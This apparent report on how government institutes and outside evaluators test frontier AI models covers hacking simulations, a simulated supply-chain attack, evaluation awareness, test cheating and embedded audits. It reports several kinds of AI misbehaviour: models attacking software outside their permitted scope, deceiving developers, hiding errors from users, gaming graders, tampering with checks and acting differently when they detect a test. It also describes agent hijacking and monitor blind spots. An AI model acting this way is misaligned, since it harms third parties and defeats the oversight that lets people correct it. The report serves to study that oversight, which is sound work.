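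UK AISI has similar voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and reached an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers dangerous abilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI-related harm. The institute works on hacking tests with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority on computer security. Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights are public, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed one such model, China's Kimi K3.

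Findings go to the developer, and the public may never see them. CAISI has evaluated models that were never released, and The Next Web could only presume that those tests had revealed important abilities. According to Hurel and colleagues, UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The headlines and summaries on its blog for those years name only five, although other results may have appeared in developers' system cards.

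Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of which weapons questions a model answers correctly would help an attacker. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking whether the institute tested thoroughly or whether the company responded.

### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI has published its hacking tests in more detail. For one test, it built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside.

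In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3.

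Ten attempts are too few to show on their own that the newer version was better, because two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, provides stronger evidence. The April version never finished it, and the May version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The model's name had not changed, so a test result can go out of date without a new model coming out.

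The network was an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against good defences. The two reports don't specify which of the developers' safeguards were active. In a later report on an incident during its hacking tests, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the institute said developers' cyber classifiers had been switched off deliberately. That makes sense for measuring ability, but the resulting scores describe what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

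The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It has separate sections for office work, administration and research, encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that the model was told only to gain control of the research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

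These results address part of the objection to The Last Ones, but several conditions still favoured the attacker. The developer's safeguards were off, and so was an important Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A network misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

Most importantly, no security team was watching. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run lasted 15.4 hours, which might have given a team time to notice and stop the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days.

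### A simulated supply-chain attack

In the network tests, UK AISI told the models to attack. It also wanted to know whether a model would attack without permission. Earlier in 2026, models had tried to slip harmful code into real open-source software during tests, including one of UK AISI's own, in which agents had internet access. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they trust and install.

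The institute therefore designed a simulation for GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra received a difficult hacking exercise with a defined target. Previous attempts at it had failed, and an internet connection appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra could stay with the permitted target or attack software projects outside the exercise to look for help. Other language models wrote the response to each of Astra's actions, so no real systems were involved. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, were off.

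Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* noted that it went through a smaller set of tests. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and made honest contributions to a project so that people would later accept its harmful code.

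Clearer instructions greatly reduced rule-breaking. In earlier counts from this simulation, published in OpenAI's system card, Astra broke the rules in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% that UK AISI published later, so the two reports must use different runs or different ways of counting. The drop within OpenAI's figures is still informative because only the instructions changed. But an agent that occasionally attacks strangers after a clear prohibition also needs some other safeguard.

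Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The main doubt about the result is whether Astra believed the targets were real. In its chain of thought, Astra often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes identified actual mistakes in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. UK AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake does not protect real victims.

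Without its classifiers, and when stuck on a hard hacking task, Astra was much more likely than its predecessor to break the rules in this way. The result does not show how often Astra would do so in public use. UK AISI also placed Astra in a simulated AI company to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case of unprompted sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes the method and reports that the models in that study could not reliably tell its simulated records from real ones.

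### Corrected claims and repaired safeguards

OpenAI's summary of the release described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence came from 54,218 tasks in its own employees' coding work. It had both models carry out the next step and used a monitor to look for serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. UK AISI got the opposite ranking, with Astra attacking outside targets more than four times as often as Sol.

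Both results can be correct, because office coding and a failing hacking exercise put different pressures on a model. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's summary would have expected Astra to be safer in general, while in the institute's test it was more dangerous in a situation where misbehaviour could do great damage. The system card described Astra's attacks in the simulation but didn't compare them with those of earlier models. UK AISI published that comparison on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released Astra.

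Outsiders can also stop a developer from reading too much into a good result. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat such low rates as substantial evidence that Astra was safe, because Apollo had little time for testing and Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Testers have been particularly successful at finding weak safeguards because they need only one attack that works. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. The technique worked against the best-protected systems.

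In July 2025, CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Early access had helped its team learn how the system worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown security holes but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker's hidden instructions take control of the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

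OpenAI presents the case as outside testing that led it to resolve vulnerabilities. The repair required expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI, because the attack needed both the software holes and the hijacking to work. The repair came after the product was on the market, so users were exposed to the flaw until then.

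## Why a passed test does not show that a model is safe

A model passes a safety test when the testers do not find the danger they were looking for. For example, it may fail at a hacking task, or never deceive its user when given the chance. Such a result can be correct and still mislead people about how the model behaves in everyday use. Some causes of error hide a danger, others exaggerate one, and several can do either.

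### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent runs without a failure, which is about 1% for 300 runs.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the model fails with probability p on each run, it gets through one run cleanly with probability 1 − p and through n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

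(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

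The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but testers can't tell from the clean record alone. In Apollo Research's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, testers who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsified data, yet a million uses would produce about 1,700 cases.

Testers can't always solve this by running more tests. A typical successful run of UK AISI's hardest network simulation cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so three million runs would cost about $500 million.

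The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testers who run each of ten scenarios 30 times have 300 runs but have tested only ten situations. If the failure depends on the situation, seeing no failures in ten scenarios leaves an upper bound of about 26% on the share of situations that trigger it, even if the testers picked the scenarios at random.

### A time horizon of 11 hours, or 270

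Testers can have plenty of data and still not know how to count it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's full chain of thought, and OpenAI also gave it a setup guide for the company's coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. METR then calculated the task length at which the model's success rate would be 50%.

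The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use for marking. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

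| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did, and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been the most informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. By comparison, METR had estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI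 model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own main test could not have supported it, and part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was testing.

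### Recognising a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability can appear without anyone intending it. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the large increase came after training aimed at the model's abilities, without any training against scheming (the covert pursuit of its own goals). Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

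What a model writes only partly shows what it can recognise, so in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them directly which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming that the models answered honestly.

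Chinese developers' models can also detect when they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness.

Evaluators who can read a model's chain of thought often count how many times it mentions a test. Heidari and colleagues found that this count can miss much of the evidence that a model can tell tests from real use. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models with public weights. At the best point inside each model, the classifier distinguished test questions from real users' questions well above chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the classifier's output barely predicted which responses did.

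The share of responses that show awareness also depends on how they are scored. Heidari and colleagues had a second AI model score responses from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower category when unsure. It found some sign of awareness in about 3% to 6% of responses from trained versions of one model family, Olmo 3. When the researchers had the same responses scored from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% received more than zero.

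### Acting on the recognition

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

Studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being in a test into models' reasoning and found little effect on the models' behavior. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. Apollo and OpenAI found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was in a test. Part of the improvement they measured after training against scheming may therefore have come from the model getting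 better at recognizing tests.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author stresses that the work took a couple of days and is very tentative, and it covers a single, rather artificial task. If the effect is general, though, a low rate of cheating in a test that Fable 5.2 can recognise is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

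OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models behaved worse in a test than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported. The test measured whether a model respects warnings, and the researchers compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The gap was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

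The model's guess about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A plausible explanation is that they mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

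*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in a different model, Qwen3-32B. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's safety score, because the direction of the effect depends on the model's guess about the test's purpose.

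UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic working environments to make tests more convincing. But OpenAI warns that an environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next, which is better at spotting invented data and obstacles that seem too convenient. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated replies from software tools are inconsistent.

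### From test scores to the laboratory

A model that shows dangerous knowledge in a test doesn't necessarily give a real person a dangerous ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked in four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with no instruction beyond safety training. A random half could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The others had only the internet.

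The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, which is not a significant difference. The models still seemed to help with parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

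Hong and colleagues suggest why high test scores may overstate how much a model helps a novice. Experts write many of the test questions and use technical language that a novice would not know. A novice may also follow a wrong answer that an expert could spot and follow up with a better question. In the trial, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in text.

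The trial does not show that AI models are harmless in biology. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. A determined group with some expertise and newer models could get more help from AI than the participants did.

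Astra scored far above human experts on SecureBio's virology questions, but that result can't show how much Astra would help a beginner. It is better evidence of how much Astra could help someone who already knows how to ask the questions and use the answers.

Simple tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported on an Anthropic paper of November 2026, which argued that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a harmful request and pass a test that ends there, but give in when a user changes the context or rephrases the request several times.

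### Little time, and a model that keeps changing

A short test, such as SecureBio's four days or Apollo Research's three with GPT-6 Astra, allows fewer runs, so the rule of three gives a higher upper bound on the rate of any failure the test did not find. It also leaves evaluators less time to check odd results, and such checks can reverse a conclusion. When peralice first skimmed the runs in which an automatic grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the flags seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

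Developers may also keep training a model during or after outside testing. ARC never had the final version of GPT-4. In Souly's sabotage study, UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage by a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, but strictly speaking that finding applies only to the snapshot. Differences between versions can matter a lot, as UK AISI found with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

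Repeating every test after every change would take too long, so evaluators sometimes assess the change instead. METR concluded from its work on GPT-5 that small further improvements were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. It later judged that, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had not changed the model's design, training incentives or available tools in ways that would invalidate this conclusion. However, outside evaluators usually depend on the developer to tell them what has changed.

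A model tested with its filters switched off can also be more dangerous than the released product. But customers may connect the released model to tools and data that no evaluator tested it with.

### What tests can establish

Testing is much better at proving that a danger exists than that it doesn't. A single genuine break-in to a test network proves that a model can do it under those conditions, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it never will. Evaluators can therefore learn more in the same time by searching for failures than by counting passes. OpenAI does this with auditing agents, AI systems given a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour in other models. Infobae reported that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user.

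This argument is stronger for abilities than for behaviour. A model can't fake a successful break-in unless it cheats, but it may ignore a warning in a test because it misunderstood the test's purpose. Testers still need to compare test results with real use to estimate how often bad behaviour would occur.

Deeper access makes both kinds of comparison easier. Records of real use can cover far more cases than any planned test, so they can reveal much rarer failures, if someone recognises them. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also change that activity directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Without such tools,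 an evaluator may have to give up. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being in a test.

METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's open cheating and by the incidents that OpenAI had detected and shared, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection and could use the same skill to evade the developer's monitors. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

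Because METR had access to confidential information when it evaluated Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on that information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

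## Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Evaluators want to work inside a developer because they can learn little from a finished model about how the company made it or uses it. During training, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who could only question the released model would have had little chance of discovering it.

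Training records also help evaluators interpret a good test result. If a model lets people switch it off in a test, it may accept being switched off in general, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that kind of test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research has argued that outsiders need the training data to tell which.

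Companies' internal use of models is equally hard to see from outside. METR examined internal models at four companies and recommended in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that outsiders periodically assess the risks of internal use across the industry. Apollo Research acknowledged in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that testers had learned useful things from querying models alone, but called for deeper access to look for threats such as deception.

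Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. A manager who skips a check or overrules a worried colleague can raise the risk without changing the model, so no test of the model would reveal the added risk.

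### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of whole companies in January 2026, two months before a METR employee first tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. They wanted the audits to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which someone judges a whole system after examining only one part. For instance, a model could pass every safety test while the company protects the model's weights so badly that criminals can steal them.

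The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

How much confidence an audit deserves depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

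| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its models | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
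| AAL-3 | Evidence on the full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Company-wide conclusions that depend less on the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The evidence can include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of management decisions, interviews with staff and figures on how the company divides its computing power. An auditor could compare the computing figures with the company's list of training runs and notice a run missing from the list.

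To protect secrets, the company could show its most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive for any auditor to see, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. An audit of a company's monitoring, for example, might expire when the company replaces the monitor. The public could receive a shortened report, while the board, senior managers and in some cases regulators would get the full one.

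They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of listed American companies. They would rely partly on insurers and governments' purchasing rules to get developers to accept audits. They do not propose giving auditors the power to stop a company's work.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be likely candidates to carry out such audits. These staff therefore have an interest in the proposal, though they also recommend a supervisor that could put a bad auditor out of business.

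### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic was the first to announce a partner after Amodei's pledge. On 18 September, six days after his essay, it named the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff.

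Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its partnership with Accenture is not exclusive, and many details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The published terms are much more specific than Anthropic's, and they differ from one assessor to the next:

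| | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attacks on models, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring, agreed in principle | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Analysis of models' internal activity during training |
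| Duration | Investment planned over five years | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access to records | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records | Versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
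| Access to staff | Direct | Employees OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works for OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Anthropic pays | Unclear | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear |
| Publication | Rules still open | Two reports | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | One report, covering released models only | Findings as the work proceeds |
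| Redaction | Rules still open | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Power to halt work | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

METR has the most freedom of the four at OpenAI, but only within one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR would set its own priorities within that run, including searching for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed.

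In October METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its agreement would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the quoted words are from OpenAI's footnote.

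Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Transluce published the terms in advance in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

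Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about it. This is the main weakness of Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, because access to such models is a main reason to embed evaluators. If the staff found that the model deceived its users inside OpenAI, the public would not learn of it from their report.

The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and independent of the company's management. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Outside testers have often had no such way to report serious findings to people who can question management's decisions.

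TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe a permanent outside presence could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators could well have noticed beforehand that OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not cover the tests involved. They would have been less likely to catch the attack as it happened, because they study records and run experiments rather than watch agents around the clock.

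Deep access also produces more material than people can read. The outside investigators of that attack had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

### Apollo's four months at OpenAI

Apollo's team of six will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions. A model might, for example, try to weaken the controls on its successors. The team will assess four claims:

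1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks on the models do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Outsiders could already test the second claim to some extent by putting a model in tempting situations, but testing the first requires training records. For example, if a programming exercise gives full marks whenever an automatic check reports success, a model that tampers with the check would receive the same reward as one that writes a good program, and training would unintentionally encourage tampering. Apollo can look for such cases because OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, including records of the model's reasoning and rewards. Apollo can also query versions of a model saved at different points in training, which may show when a behaviour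 began.

A clean record of internal use means little unless OpenAI's monitors could have recognised subversion. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-6 Astra to hide deliberate mistakes, the monitor missed most of them. The other claims therefore depend most on the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning, and that claim is far from certain.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but outsiders will struggle to check it because embarrassing training records are nearly always confidential too.

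The rules on talking to employees are stricter still. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who is not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Employees therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo this way without the company knowing. That probably matters more than how many people are on the list, because the employees with the most worrying information may also have the most to fear from speaking openly.

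Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days because it slowed training. Apollo can report the gap if it finds evidence of it in the monitoring records. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

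There is a decent argument for such a rule, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and publishing a rumour could do unfair damage. But the rule most restricts evidence about things nobody wrote down, which is the evidence interviews are best for gathering.

Apollo considers OpenAI's consent to publish the conditions and limits of the work essential to the agreement. Apollo's two reports, one on incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detection, will also list questions it could not assess. When OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

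This right makes refusals visible, so refusing hurts OpenAI's reputation. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement about monitoring will trust its claims about monitoring less, but they still won't know what the statement was or whether the gap is trivial or dangerous. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step but still wants the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

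### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The most substantial result of deep access so far comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The study began before Amodei's pledge and is separate from it. Faster research affects safety because it leaves less time to prepare for each new ability.

METR had already examined the question using documents. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and imprecise questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and received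 answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could find faults in Anthropic's argument with this material, but it needed the underlying data to make its own measurement of the speed-up.

For the second review, Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR's report, published on 5 November, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

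The most direct evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

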